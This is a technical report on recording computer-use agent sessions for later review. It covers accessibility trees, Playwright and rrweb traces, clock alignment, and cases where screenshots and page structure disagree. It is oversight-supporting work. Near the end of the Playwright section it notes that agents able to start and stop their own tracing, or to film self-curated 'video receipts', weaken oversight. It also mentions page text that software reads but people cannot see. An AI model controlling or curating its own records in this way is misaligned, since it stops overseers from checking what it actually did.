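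The accessible name can also be better evidence than the video. Many mail programs have a row of small icons without words, and in compressed video the archive icon can look much like the delete icon. If the markup is `<button aria-label="Archive"><svg>…</svg></button>`, the name identifies the button. Label in Name doesn't apply here, because there is no visible text for the name to match. The reviewer is relying on the developer to have labeled the button correctly, and the developer may have copied it from somewhere else and forgotten to change the label.

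Sun and colleagues describe a related example involving a whole page. An agent ended a shopping task on a screen of cheap shoes, and the image looked right. But the accessibility tree showed that the page was a keyword search instead of the category page, and it listed prices above the limit.

### How often names are missing or wrong

The best-known survey is the WebAIM Million, an automated check of a million home pages that the accessibility organisation WebAIM runs every year. Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* gives the 2026 results. About 51% of home pages had a form field without a label, 46.3% had an empty link and 30.6% had an empty button. All three figures were slightly higher than in WebAIM (2025).

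These figures are shares of pages, so 30.6% is not the share of buttons without a name. HTTP Archive's *Accessibility* (2025), which draws on a monthly crawl of 17 million sites, counts individual controls. About 9% of buttons on desktop pages and 11% on mobile pages had no accessible name, and neither did about a quarter of form fields. Another quarter of fields got their name from the grey placeholder text inside them. WebAIM doesn't accept a placeholder as a label, and in 2025 it classed 34.2% of fields as improperly labelled. The two samples also differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

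For reviewing agent sessions, the main weakness of both surveys is that they mostly count missing names. A payment button with an aria-label of "Continue" would pass, whatever its visible text. WebAIM's tool examines the page after its scripts and styles have run, but only on home pages, and payment buttons are usually several steps further in. HTTP Archive reports that 28% to 29% of buttons get their name from an aria-label. Many of these will be icons with sensible names, but they are the buttons whose name and visible text can differ. *This, Still Not for Everyone* (Ott, 2026) reports that home pages' use of ARIA, the family of attributes that includes aria-label, rose 27% in a year.

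Huq and colleagues did measure mismatches, on 90 websites that they had AI coding agents build. They ran three automated checkers at several points while a program used each site. Thirty-six of the sites failed Label in Name, with an average of 8.69 faulty controls each. The sites came from only three project briefs, so the 40% failure rate is not an estimate for the whole web, but it suggests that the problem won't disappear as AI writes more of the web's code. None of these surveys reports how many names went out of date during a visit, or how many controls shared a name.

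### What shortened trees leave out

Accessibility trees can be very long, so programs usually shorten them before a model reads them. Sun and colleagues' checker, VeriCUA, writes one line per node, with its number, role, name and up to ten properties, such as whether a box is ticked. Its limits are fairly typical of what a reviewer might encounter:

| Rule in VeriCUA | What can disappear |
|---|---|
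| Drop nodes that have no name and none of the ten properties | An icon button without a label |
| Cut names to 110 characters | The end of a long label |
| Return at most 150 lines per read | The lower part of a long page |
| Return at most 40 lines per query | Later matches for a common name |
| When searching across steps, return the first match in each of up to 12 steps | Repeated matches within a step, and matches in further steps |

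The first rule removes some of the buttons that are already hardest to identify. If an agent clicks an unnamed bin icon, the shortened tree may have no line for it. The button might still appear in a tree saved just after the click, because clicking a button often gives it keyboard focus, and focus is one of the properties VeriCUA keeps.

Shortening a name can change its meaning. Suppose the printer shop has a checkbox labelled "I have read the terms of sale and the returns policy, and I want the shop to deliver my printer to my office, with insurance for €15 a month". A cut at 110 characters would end the name after "office,", so the shortened tree would show that the agent had ticked a box about delivery, with no mention of insurance.

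Ordinary pages can exceed the 150-line limit. WebAIM counted an average of 1,257 elements on a home page in 2025, though many of them have no line in the tree. If a shop lists 40 printers and each takes five lines, a single read stops after the thirtieth. VeriCUA usefully reports how many nodes it left out, and the checker can then search for a particular printer.

It can do this because it shortens the tree when reading it, so the recording still contains the original. An operator who shortens trees before storing them can't recover the insurance charge later. It is safer to store the full tree and give reviewers a shortened copy.

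### Storing the name, the text and a picture together

An operator could avoid many of these problems by saving three things for every click: the target's accessible name, its rendered text, and a small image of it cut from the screen. This is what they would contain for the examples above:

| Case | Name | Rendered text | Image | Can the reviewer identify the control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed bin icon | None | None | A bin | Probably |
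| Payment button | "Continue" | "Pay 499" | "Pay 499" | Yes |
| Price not updated | "Pay €189" | "Pay €204" | "Pay €204" | Yes |
| Offer in a picture | "Offer" | None | "Printer €169, today only" | Yes |
| Small archive icon | "Archive" | None | An unclear box | Yes, if the name is right |
| One of three "Add to basket" buttons | "Add to basket" | "Add to basket" | "Add to basket" | No |

The last row fails because all three items describe only the button, not its surroundings. A wider image that includes the printer's name would solve this, and so would saving the names of the elements around the button.

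The rendered text can differ from what was visible on screen. A script would normally read it from the `innerText` property, which includes transparent words but omits text added by a stylesheet. It also returns nothing for an older kind of form button, `<input type="submit" value="Pay 499">`, whose label is in an attribute. Of the three, only the image shows what was visible.

The recorder must capture a button's accessible name, visible text and image just before the agent clicks it. Many payment buttons change to "Processing…" as soon as someone clicks them, so a slightly late recording would have all three agree with each other but not show what the agent clicked.

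Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026), in *A11y-CUA Dataset*, built a recorder that comes close to this. It films the screen and, for each click, saves the Windows accessibility interface's description of the element under the pointer. It saves a web page's own tree only when the page loads or its address changes. The hotel booking stays on one page, so the saved tree could date from the first step, and the reviewer would have to rely on the click entry and the video.

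None of this directly tests whether the three items help reviewers. The closest result is from Sun and colleagues, whose checker settled 75% of WebArena runs when given both screenshots and trees and 33% when given only screenshots, though its overall accuracy was 80% in both cases.

A program could also flag any click where the name differs from the rendered text. Judging by Huq and colleagues' sites, it would flag a lot of clicks, and many of the differences would be as harmless as "Go to course catalog". The operator could limit the flags to clicks that pay, send or delete something. To find those clicks, the program would have to search the rendered text and the image as well as the name, because a search of the names alone would miss the button that charged 499.

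## Recording desktop programs through accessibility interfaces

When an agent switches from the browser to a desktop spreadsheet or mail program, the operator usually can no longer use rrweb or CDP. The main structured record of a desktop program is its accessibility tree, whose quality depends on the program's developers.

### Why desktop programs have no common DOM

Web pages arrive as HTML, so every browser can build the same kind of tree from them. Desktop programs use different toolkits, and each toolkit has its own objects for windows and buttons. *Accessibility APIs*, Engber's slides for Mac developers, gives an early example. Apple's Carbon toolkit had objects called WindowRef and ControlRef, while its Cocoa toolkit had NSWindow and NSControl. Apple solved this with a common object, the UIElement, that could stand for a control from either toolkit.

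Windows has a similar layer, UI Automation. According to Microsoft's *UI Automation Overview*, one toolkit stores a button's label in a property called Content, another stores it in Caption, and an HTML image has ALT text. UI Automation presents all three as "Name".

Apple and Microsoft designed their accessibility interfaces so that assistive software could describe and operate controls, not redraw them. A reviewer can learn from the accessibility tree that a window has an enabled "Save" button and which rectangle it occupies, but can't use the tree to replay the window as rrweb replays a web page.

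### Trees, properties, events and actions

| | UI Automation on Windows | Accessibility API on macOS |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | Starts at the desktop | Starts at one application or at a system-wide object |
| Properties | Name, control type and others, with extra ones for particular abilities, such as expanding | Role, title, value, position, size and others |
| Events | The recorder registers for particular events and can request property values with them | The recorder registers for notifications |
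| Actions | Methods for giving input to a control | Named actions, such as AXPress for a button |

Linux desktops generally use AT-SPI, the Assistive Technology Service Provider Interface. Chromium has to work with AT-SPI and other platforms' accessibility interfaces, and its documentation says they share a tree of objects, events that report changes to the tree, and actions that assistive software can request.

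A Mac recorder can work down from the top of the accessibility tree or look up the element at a given point on the screen, as a developer explains in *Where does the accessibility hierarchy "start"?* (Apple mailing list, 2006). The second method is similar to a browser's hit test.

Accessibility events are less dependable than a browser's mutation observer. Apple's standard controls send notifications automatically, but Apple's *Accessibility Functions* tells developers of custom controls to send their own, for instance when a value changes. The documentation for Hammerspoon, a Mac automation program, warns that no application is required to provide any of the usual notifications. On Windows, a program can avoid unnecessary work by sending events only when another program is listening. A recorder should therefore register for events before the session starts, and a reviewer shouldn't treat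 a missing event as proof that nothing changed.

The Windows recorder should also run under the same user account as the programs it records, because UI Automation doesn't connect processes that different users started through the "Run as" command.

### The A11y-CUA recorder

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues built their Windows recorder to compare how sighted and blind people use computers. Sixteen people each did 60 everyday tasks, which produced 40.4 hours of recordings and 158,325 events. The recorder first closes almost every open window, so that each task starts from a similar state, and then saves several streams on one timeline:

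| Stream | When the recorder saves it |
|---|---|
| Screen video and system sound | Continuously |
| Mouse presses and releases, with the element under the pointer | At each press and release |
| Pointer movement | About twice a second |
| Drags, with the starting and ending elements | When the pointer has moved at least 6 pixels with a button held |
| Keys and shortcuts, with the focused element | At each key press, except for modifier keys pressed alone |
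| Windows accessibility tree | When focus moves to a different window, or when the tree has changed after a 15-second cooldown |
| Accessibility settings, such as the magnifier | When a check, made every second, finds a change |
| Web page DOM and accessibility tree | When a page loads or its address changes |
| Typing and focus changes in a web page | When they happen |

The recorder saves the element under the pointer at both the press and the release, so a reviewer can spot a click that began on one control and ended on another. It also labels shortcuts with their likely purpose, so Ctrl+C appears as a copy, but the label doesn't show that the program copied anything.

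The 15-second cooldown limits the number of trees but leaves long gaps between them. Sighted participants performed 0.79 actions per second on average, or about 12 in 15 seconds. Their average task took 92 seconds, enough for about six trees if they stayed in one window. A value that changed and changed back between two trees would appear only in the video or, if someone typed it, in the key presses.

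An agent's operator can read the accessibility tree just before sending each action, but software that records human work can't reliably do this because a person's next click is unpredictable.

### Whether Windows can see inside a web page

The recorder uses a Chrome extension for web pages. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues say that operating-system interfaces can read only the browser's outer parts, such as tabs and the address bar, because the page's tree is in a sandboxed process. This is not true in general. Chromium's *How Chrome Accessibility Works, Part 2* confirms that the sandboxed process can't communicate with the operating system, but it sends the page's accessibility tree, and every later change, to the main browser process, which keeps a full copy and uses it to respond to the operating system's requests.

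Screen readers depend on this arrangement. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues installed two of them, JAWS and NVDA, on their laptops. Both have long read whole web pages from top to bottom. According to Mozilla, Firefox on a Mac also translates its page elements and events into those of the operating system.

The researchers may still have seen what they describe. According to Chromium's *Content Accessibility Support*, Chrome doesn't make page content available through accessibility interfaces until "web accessibility" is on, and Chrome typically turns it on after detecting an assistive tool. If Chrome doesn't recognise a recorder as such a tool, the recorder may get the toolbar and an empty page. Chrome also waits to turn the setting on for a hidden tab until someone brings the tab into view.

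The browser version can matter too. *Native UI Automation for Windows in Chromium* (Beaudry, 2025) reports that until Chrome 138, UI Automation reached Chrome through a translation layer in Windows that added delay and made results less reliable.

Chrome can turn accessibility off again during a session. In August 2025, Chromium's source code contained a rule that did this after 30 seconds and at least three user inputs in which no program had used the accessibility interface, though the developers wrote in a comment that they might remove it. A recorder that read the tree once a minute could therefore lose the page's contents partway through. The operator can keep accessibility on for the whole session by starting Chrome with the switch `--force-renderer-accessibility=complete`.

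The extension is still useful because it saves the DOM and styles, which the accessibility tree leaves out. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues say it is meant to catch changes within a page, but it misses many of them because it doesn't save a new tree while the address stays the same.

### Changes while a tree is being read

Liu and colleagues recorded an agent using their Tactile tools to schedule a Zoom meeting for Friday from 8 to 9 p.m., in a trace of eleven snapshots. Tactile kept 52 candidate controls from the opening window after filtering. A later snapshot with the scheduling window open had 412 elements, and one with the date picker open had 468. Liu and colleagues don't say whether they filtered these two snapshots, so the counts may not be comparable with the 52.

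Tactile gives the model a short list of candidate controls but keeps the full observation in the trace. A reviewer can therefore tell whether a control was missing from the program's accessibility tree or Tactile had filtered it out before the model chose. Tactile can also press a button through the button's accessibility action instead of moving the mouse, in which case the trace identifies the button directly.

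Reading each tree took between 0.24 and 0.85 seconds. During that time the program keeps running, so the snapshot doesn't describe a single instant. If the recorder reads element *i* at time *tᵢ*, the snapshot contains

S = {x₁(t₁), x₂(t₂), …, xₙ(tₙ)}

where xᵢ(tᵢ) is the element's state when the recorder reached it. Suppose a download window shows both a percentage and the time remaining, and both change at time c. If t₁ < c < t₂, the snapshot has the old percentage with the new time, a pair that the window never displayed. This is the same loss of temporal coherence as in an archived web page, squeezed into less than a second.

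If the window updates once a second and readings start at random moments, a reading that takes 0.24 seconds has a 24% chance of including an update, and one that takes 0.85 seconds has an 85% chance. The two values mismatch only if the window updates after one is read and before the other is. If they are read 0.1 seconds apart, about 10% of snapshots would contain a mismatch.

Elements can also move while the recorder is reading the tree. If a file jumps from the bottom of a list to the top after the recorder has read the top, the snapshot won't contain it. A file that moves the other way can appear twice. And if a dialog closes while the recorder is reading it, the recorder may save only part of its tree, which a reviewer could mistake for poor accessibility support in the program.

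Chrome's copy of a page's tree avoids some of this because Chromium applies each update to it as a unit. But an outside program still reads one element at a time, so an update can arrive between two reads. Unlike most desktop programs, Chromium also has experimental support for saving a tree with its later updates and replaying them without the page, which is close to DOM replay for accessibility data.

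An operator can reduce the problem by pausing the agent during each reading, which prevents changes caused by its next action but not those caused by timers or incoming messages. The recorder should therefore save each reading's start and end times and any events that arrived in between, and read the tree again if something important changed. At Zoom's reading speeds, pausing for one reading per step would add 16 to 57 seconds to a run of 67.54 steps, the average for people doing Shen and colleagues' tasks.

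### Programs that expose little

Many programs have gaps in their trees even when nothing moves. Muryn, Sumyk and colleagues (2025), in *Screen2AX*, checked two groups of Mac programs by drawing the boxes from each program's tree over its window and judging the result by eye:

| Accessibility support | 99 popular free programs | 452 randomly chosen programs |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 36.4% | 29.4% |
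| Partial | 45.9% | 37.8% |
| None | 17.7% | 32.7% |

"Full" means that every element on the screen was in the tree, in the right place and sensibly grouped. "None" includes programs that exposed only the window's close, minimize and maximize buttons. The paper's introduction gives different figures for the random group (33% full, 27% partial and 40% none), but full support is about a third in both versions.

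The test did not measure how well each element was described, so a window full of unnamed buttons could count as fully supported. Its grouping criteria were strict, however, and some programs that lost marks on them probably still have trees a reviewer could use. The figures apply only to Macs.

Muryn and colleagues also found accessibility trees that were misleading instead of empty. Some still listed elements that had disappeared or that a pop-up had covered. Others gave the wrong position for a control, or described a button as plain text because its developer had built it from a generic component.

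The gaps in the accessibility tree are often in the part of the program where the work happens. In the video editor CapCut, Liu and colleagues could read the menus, dialogs and export controls from the tree, but they needed images for the timeline, the preview and the handles for trimming a clip. In WeChat, a messaging program, they often needed images for the chat history too. If an agent cut ten seconds from a film, the tree might show that it opened and exported the project, but not that it made the cut. Games commonly draw their whole interface in a way that leaves it out of the tree.

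A remote desktop has the same effect on every program inside it. In Shen and colleagues' cross-platform tasks, a Windows or Ubuntu desktop shows an Android phone in a window, and the agent operates the phone by clicking in that window. The desktop's tree would presumably contain the window but none of the phone's buttons. The solution is to run the recorder on the device being controlled, as Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues did with the laptop their remote participants used.

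Some programs, like Chrome, build an accessibility tree only on request, so the first reading may be nearly empty. An operator should take a test reading and check that it contains content from the document, not just the toolbar.

If a program has no usable accessibility tree, a model can construct one from a screenshot. Muryn and colleagues' system finds the elements, describes them and arranges them in groups. In reconstructing complete trees, it had an F1 score of 77%, a measure that penalizes both missed and invented items. A reviewer could run it on an old video and search the result for a button. But the tree would be derived from the picture, so it couldn't serve as independent evidence against it.

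### A spreadsheet edit and a save dialog (invented example)

Suppose an agent has to change one figure in a budget spreadsheet and save the result under a new name. A recorder runs throughout and saves accessibility trees according to A11y-CUA's rules. The spreadsheet program exposes its visible cells.

| Time | What happens | Tree saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The spreadsheet comes to the front | B7 is 1,200 and the total is 8,300 |
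| 4 s | The agent selects B7, types 1450 and presses Enter | None |
| 8 s | The agent opens the save dialog | The file name is "budget.xlsx" |
| 10 s | The agent types "budget-final" | None |
| 12 s | The agent clicks "Save", and a warning appears | "budget-final.xlsx already exists. Replace it?" |
| 13 s | The agent clicks "Yes", and both dialogs close | B7 is 1,450 and the total is 8,550 |

The trees capture the edit well because the spreadsheet regained focus afterwards and the recorder saved its tree again. They capture the save dialog less well because the recorder read it only when it opened. The dialog closed five seconds later, long before the cooldown ended, so its only tree has the old file name.

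| Detail | Key presses and clicks | Change events, if the program sends them | Trees | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B7's old and new values | New value only | New value and time | Both | Both, if legible |
| New total | No | Possibly | Yes | Yes, if in view |
| New file name | The characters typed | The field's new value | Only in the warning | Yes |
| The warning | A click on "Yes" | A window opening | Yes, if the reading finished in time | Yes |
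| Contents of the replaced file | No | No | No | No |

The key presses alone aren't enough to determine the file name. If the old name wasn't selected when the agent started typing, the field could have contained "budget-finalbudget.xlsx". The video would show what the field contained, and so would the accessibility tree if it was read just before the click on "Save".

The click on "Yes" is the step that most needs a good record, and understanding it requires the text of a dialog that was open for one second. If the agent had answered in 0.2 seconds, the recorder might have saved only part of the warning. An input log would then show that the agent agreed to something, but not that it was replacing a file.

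If the program drew its grid as a single picture, the trees and change events would contain neither value of B7, and the reviewer would have only the video and the keystrokes. Even with every stream intact, the recording would not show what was in the old "budget-final.xlsx", so the operator would need a copy of the folder from before the session.

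## Traces that combine page snapshots, images and network logs

In the spreadsheet example, the reviewer needed key presses, accessibility trees and video to follow one edit. A combined trace puts such streams in one file or bundle and aligns them by time, so the reviewer can select an action and see the page, images and network requests from that moment.

To combine a video, an action log and a network log into one trace, an operator needs a common clock, or known differences between clocks, and identifiers that link each action to its tab and its snapshots. Without these, the files are still separate records, even if each covers the whole session. The video may count time from its first frame, the action log from the first command, and the network log may use clock times. If the agent added three printers to the basket, a reviewer would have to match each click to its request by hand.

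### Inside a Playwright trace

Playwright's developers built its trace format for debugging software tests, but agents can use Playwright too, and their sessions produce the same kind of file. docs.rs' *Crate playwright_rs_trace*, the documentation for an independent program that reads these files, describes version 8 of the format, which Playwright 1.59 writes. The trace is a zip file with these main parts:

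| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Action log | For each command, a "before" event, sometimes the input coordinates, any log lines, and an "after" event |
| DOM snapshots | The HTML of each frame in the page |
| Film strip | JPEG images from a screencast |
| Network log | Requests and replies, in a form close to HAR |
| Resources | Stylesheets, pictures and other files, each named by a hash of its contents |
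| Other events | Console messages, dialogs, downloads, and pages opening or closing |

HAR, short for HTTP Archive, is a common JSON format for listing a browser's requests with their responses and timings. A call ID links the "before" and "after" events of one command, but the network log is a separate stream. When a reviewer selects an action, Playwright's viewer can narrow the network list to requests made during that action. The list would also include a request from a timer that fired during the action, so the action may not have caused every request shown.

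Playwright saves up to three snapshots per action, depending on the action's type: Before, when the program calls the command; Action, at the moment of input; and After. The Action snapshot highlights the target element and marks the click point. If the Action snapshot is missing, the viewer substitutes another, according to the code in Playwright's *chore: show snapshot for test.step*. Two identical tabs can therefore mean that nothing changed or that Playwright saved only one of the snapshots.

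The film strip is more useful for finding the right moment than for reading small text. In October 2023, the source code in *fix(trace): do not allow after w/o before* (pavelfeldman, 2023) set the frames to 800 by 600 pixels, so a 1280 by 720 page would shrink to about 800 by 450. Since version 1.63, an operator can also save a screenshot and an accessibility snapshot at every action, according to Playwright's *Release notes*. The viewer shows the two side by side, and pointing at a node in the accessibility snapshot highlights it in the screenshot.

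According to Playwright's *Tracing* reference, the "snapshots" option controls both the DOM snapshots and the network log, so an operator who turns it off to save space also loses the network log.

### How the viewer rebuilds a page

When Playwright saves a snapshot, it adds details that ordinary HTML lacks, such as scroll positions and the rectangles occupied by frames and canvases. The viewer turns the snapshot into a page, which it hides at first to prevent flickering. A script in the page then restores the scroll positions, loads the saved frames and marks the click.

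The viewer loads the rebuilt page's stylesheets and pictures from the stored resources. If the trace has several replies from one address, the viewer uses the last one before the snapshot's timestamp. A delivery map that refreshes every ten seconds should therefore appear as it was when the snapshot was taken, whereas an rrweb player that has only the map's address would fetch the current map.

The developers corrected this lookup more than once. The viewer used to take the first match, which could be a request that the browser had abandoned. Playwright's *fix(trace viewer): prefer latest resource with the same url* made it prefer the last match, which a code comment describes only as "most likely" the one in use. The viewer could also confuse a request for a file with a request for just its headers, which usually has an empty reply. Playwright's *fix(snapshots): match resources by method*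 addressed this and also sorted the resources by time, because the trace file lists them by when Playwright retrieved their contents.

A slow reply could still cause an error. Suppose the browser requests a new map at 9.9 seconds, Playwright saves a snapshot at 10.0, and the map arrives at 10.4. If requests are sorted by start time, as seems likely, the rebuilt page will contain a map that the browser hadn't yet received.

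Canvas content needs a different method, because the drawing isn't in the DOM or among the downloaded files. Playwright 1.49 began filling canvases in snapshots with a preview, and version 1.50 turned the preview off by default because it was "error-prone". To make the preview, the code in Playwright's *feat(trace-viewer): render iframe canvas in trace viewer* takes a screenshot of the visible page, cuts out the canvas's saved rectangle, and stretches that piece over the canvas in the rebuilt page.

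In the printer shop, suppose the map of pick-up points measures 640 by 360 pixels on a 1280 by 720 page. In an 800 by 450 image of that page, the map measures 400 by 225, so the viewer has to enlarge a blurred copy. The copy would include any part of the consent banner that covered the map, and it would lack anything below the visible part of the page. A reviewer who turns on the canvas preview gets a warning that it "May not be accurate", according to Playwright's *Add setting for display canvas content in snapshots*. With the preview off, a checkerboard fills the canvas.

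Cypress, whose testing service has its own replay, first left canvas capture off because large canvases might slow down recording. It turned canvas capture on for all projects after seeing few performance problems among the customers who had asked for it.

### Adding the printer to the basket (invented example)

Suppose the agent reads the product page half a second after it loads, when the printer costs €189. The price rises to €204 at 2,000 milliseconds. At 4,000 milliseconds, the agent sends Playwright a command to click the button named "Add to basket". The command finishes at 4,110 milliseconds, before the shop's server has responded.

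At 4,520, a panel opens with the box "Two-year warranty, €29" already ticked. The panel closes at 6,500, and the shop's script adds the warranty to the basket. The agent's next action begins at 7,000.

| Reviewer's question | Part of the trace | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent ask for? | Action log | A click on the button named "Add to basket" |
| Which control did Playwright target? | Action snapshot | The highlighted button and the click mark |
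| What was the state before? | Before snapshot | €204 and an empty basket |
| What was the state after? | After snapshot | Still an empty basket, because the shop hadn't replied |
| Did the shop accept the printer? | Network log | A reply listing one printer at €204 |
| Who added the warranty? | Network log and action log | A second basket request at 6,500, with no action from the agent near that time |
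| Could the agent have refused it? | Film strip | A panel that was open for about two seconds, in small print |
| Which price had the agent received? | Possibly none | The Before snapshot has €204, but the agent read €189 |

The warranty panel opened and closed between two snapshots. The next Before snapshot, at 7,000, shows a basket total of €233 but not the panel. Without the film strip, the reviewer would know that the shop had added a warranty but not that it had offered a chance to decline it.

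The last row could lead to a wrong accusation. Playwright's snapshots record the page when the agent acted, which here was three and a half seconds after it read the page. Turning on accessibility snapshots wouldn't help, because Playwright also saves those when the agent acts. To show what the agent read, the operator has to save the text or image sent to the model.

If the agent clicks an element by a reference such as Playwright's "e15" instead of by its name, the operator also has to save the page description that assigned the reference. The trace doesn't show what the shop's database contains, but the server's replies in the network log are better evidence of that than an image of the shopping basket.

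### Cloudflare, WebdriverIO and NorthCUA

Cloudflare's recordings would have captured the warranty panel, with its text and ticked box readable at full size, because rrweb saves changes as they happen. Cloudflare can also export each tab's network log as HAR 1.2, which other programs can read. However, Cloudflare provides no images, and the customer's own program has to log the agent's commands.

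The *Trace Player* in WebdriverIO, an open-source automation library for browsers and phones, rebuilds the page from recorded DOM changes and field values. If the trace also has video, the reviewer can check a suspicious replay by switching from "Snapshot" to "Screencast". The rebuilt page shows the state at the selected action even where the recorder saved no image. The timeline marks clicks with blue dots and typing with green bars, and a separate tab lists the roles and accessible names for the selected command.

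These players are mainly for people, but the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (NorthCUA Team, 2026) describes a system in which another AI agent, the evaluator, searches the record. NorthCUA trains computer-use agents, and its developers need to know which of a very large number of runs succeeded. For web tasks, the system keeps screenshots, page snapshots, action results and files from the browser. Desktop runs have no DOM to snapshot, so their records contain only screenshots, action results and files.

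The evaluator starts with the request, the criteria for success and a short view of the run. It has two groups of tools:

| Tools | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|
| Recorded evidence | Retrieve particular steps, screenshots, tool results and saved files |
| Live state | Take new screenshots, run read-only shell commands, and use the program or browser that the agent left open |

If the task was to export a report as a PDF, the action log can show that the agent gave the export command. A file check shows that a PDF exists, and the evaluator can open it to compare its contents with the source. The evaluator must give evidence for each judgment and state any uncertainty, and it can leave a question unresolved.

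An evaluator that inspects a live session might change it. If it opened the printer shop's basket and closed the warranty panel, a later reviewer could think the agent had closed the panel. NorthCUA saves the final evidence before the inspection begins and logs the evaluator's operations separately. An operator who gives a reviewer, whether a person or a model, access to a live session should do the same.

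Playwright traces are becoming easier for programs to search as well. TestDino's *Playwright 2026 release summary* shows commands that list a trace's actions, filter them by text and open one by number. A model can use these commands to look up step 9 without reading the whole file.

### Clocks, delays, steps and tabs

An operator who combines streams from different programs has to convert their times to one scale. If an event has recorded time *u*, its actual time on the common scale is

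t = u − b − d

where *b* is how far the stream's clock runs ahead of the common clock, and *d* is the delay between the event and the moment the recorder timestamps it.

A computer's wall clock gives the time of day, but it can jump when the computer corrects it. A monotonic clock only moves forward, so it is good for measuring intervals, but its zero point is arbitrary and differs between machines. Playwright uses monotonic times to sort resources, while WebdriverIO places its film-strip images by wall clock. Converting between the two clocks is much easier if the recorder saves a reading of both at the start and end of each stream.

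The delay matters most for images, because the browser has to draw, compress and send each one. If the recorder timestamps an image on arrival, the image shows the page as it was slightly before that time. Since version 1.61, Playwright has supplied the time when the browser presented each frame, so a program that receives the frames no longer has to estimate the delay.

A HAR file can also lack information that a reviewer needs. Playwright's "minimal" mode records only what a program needs to replay the responses, so it leaves out timings, sizes and the page each request belonged to. The response contents are optional too, and a file saved with the "omit" setting shows that the shop responded but not what price it gave.

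Step numbers can be ambiguous when used instead of clock times to align streams. One NorthCUA step is one decision by the model and may contain several clicks, so each click needs its own number within the step. Streams can also be off by one. If the image numbered 12 comes from before action 12 in one file and from after it in another, every image will be paired with the wrong page state.

Tabs need identifiers that don't depend on their position, since the second tab becomes the first when the agent closes the one before it. If two tabs show similar printers, a record with the correct time but the wrong tab is no use. Cloudflare labels both the DOM events and the network log with the browser's own ID for the tab.

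### A 300-millisecond error (invented example)

Suppose the page recorder and the image recorder run on different machines, and the image recorder's clock is 300 milliseconds slow. The price still changes from €189 to €204 at 2,000 milliseconds, but this time the agent clicks "Add to basket" at 1,850.

| Actual time of image | Time on its label | Price in the image | Page state at the labelled time | Match? |
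|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,900 ms | 1,600 ms | €189 | €189 | Yes |
| 2,150 ms | 1,850 ms | €204 | €189 | No |
| 2,400 ms | 2,100 ms | €204 | €204 | Yes |

The image labelled 1,850 appears next to the click and shows €204. A reviewer would conclude that the screen showed a price above the limit when the agent clicked, but the price rose 150 milliseconds later.

Here *b* is −300 and *d* is zero, so the correct time is 1,850 + 300 = 2,150. To find *b*, the operator can look for a change that appears in both streams. The DOM log records the new price, €204, at 2,000. If the recorder takes an image every 100 milliseconds, the first image that shows €204 comes between 2,000 and 2,100. If that image is labeled 1,750, the clock is 250 to 350 milliseconds behind. A visible flash at the start of the session would also work, though the agent's own screenshots shouldn't include it.

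Most images in this session would match the page state despite the error, because only those taken within 300 milliseconds after a change would be mismatched. With one visible change every three seconds, that is about 10% of randomly timed images, so checking a few quiet moments would probably miss the problem. The error can also grow, since a clock that gains 50 microseconds per second is off by another 180 milliseconds after an hour. An operator should therefore compare the clocks at both the start and end of a long session before treating a difference between an image and a page as a real conflict.

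### Why debugging a test is easier

A developer who opens a failed test knows what should have happened because the test is a script, and Playwright's viewer highlights the line that produced each action. With an agent, that line may be general code that carries out whatever the model requested. The reason for the action is in the model's output, which a browser trace doesn't normally contain.

Tests also specify their expected results, and when one fails, the viewer puts a red mark on the timeline. An agent can buy the wrong printer without causing any error, which leaves nothing to mark. Playwright's settings for saving traces can also depend on test results. It recommends recording on the first retry of a failed test, and another setting deletes the traces of successful tests. Under either setting, an operator would have no trace of a wrong purchase that caused no error. A retry could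 also place a second order, and the trace would describe the second attempt.

Developers usually run tests on a site they control, where they can use fake card numbers, set the page's clock, replace server replies and run the test again. When an agent uses a live shop, the price may be different an hour later, so the first recording may be the only one. By default, Playwright packs the trace into a zip file at the end. Its "live" option is worth considering because it updates the files during the session and should leave at least a partial record if the program crashes.

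The viewer's click mark is designed for tests, where clicks are expected to land at the centre of the target. If a recorded click is off-centre, the viewer shows a warning that suggests the recorder and viewer ran on different operating systems. But an agent that chooses its own coordinates may have clicked near the edge of the button.

Finally, unlike a test, an agent can sometimes control whether it is recorded. Playwright's *Tracing* guide for agents describes tools that let the model start and stop the trace itself, which makes the trace as weak for oversight as an OpenHands recording. Playwright's "agentic video receipts" call for the same caution, because the agent films a demonstration after finishing its work, chooses what to include and adds its own chapter titles. Such a video can show that a discount code works, but it doesn't record the work that came before the demonstration.

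## When the image and the page structure disagree

Even with accurate clocks, an image and a page snapshot of the same step can contradict each other. Which one is right depends on what the reviewer wants to find out.

In another invented example from the printer shop, the agent clicks the pin for Station Street on the map of pick-up points. The map highlights Station Street, but a bug in the shop's script puts the code for Harbour Road in the order form. The server rejects that code because the Harbour Road point is full and saves the customer's home address instead.

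| Question | Answer | Record that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| What could someone see? | Station Street | A screenshot |
| What received the input? | The map's canvas element | The target of the browser's click event |
| What value did the page hold? | The code for Harbour Road | A DOM record that includes field values |
| What did the shop save? | The home address | The shop's database |

All four answers are correct. A reviewer needs the screenshot to judge whether the agent picked the wrong place, and the database to find out where the printer is going.

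### Seven causes of disagreement

| Cause | Example | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Different capture times | The image shows €189 and the DOM contains €204 | Both timestamps, and any DOM change between them |
| A covered or off-screen element | The DOM contains "Add to basket", but the image doesn't show it | The element's position and the stacking order |
| Content absent from the DOM | The image shows five map pins, but the DOM has a single canvas | Whether a canvas, a video or a native control fills that area |
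| An outdated accessibility tree | The image shows a ticked box that the tree lists as unticked | The DOM from the same moment, if the operator saved it |
| Masking | The image shows a quantity of "2", but the DOM recording has an asterisk | The recorder's masking settings |
| A replay error | The replay shows a banner that is missing from the agent's screenshot | The stored events, and anything the player fetched later |
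| Different content for people and software | The page contains text that software can read but people can't see | Which version the agent received |

The image and the page structure can disagree and both be accurate if they were captured at different times, if something covers an element, or if the page uses a canvas. An outdated tree, masking or a replay error makes one record unreliable, but the reviewer can usually ignore that record for the affected detail and still use the rest of it.

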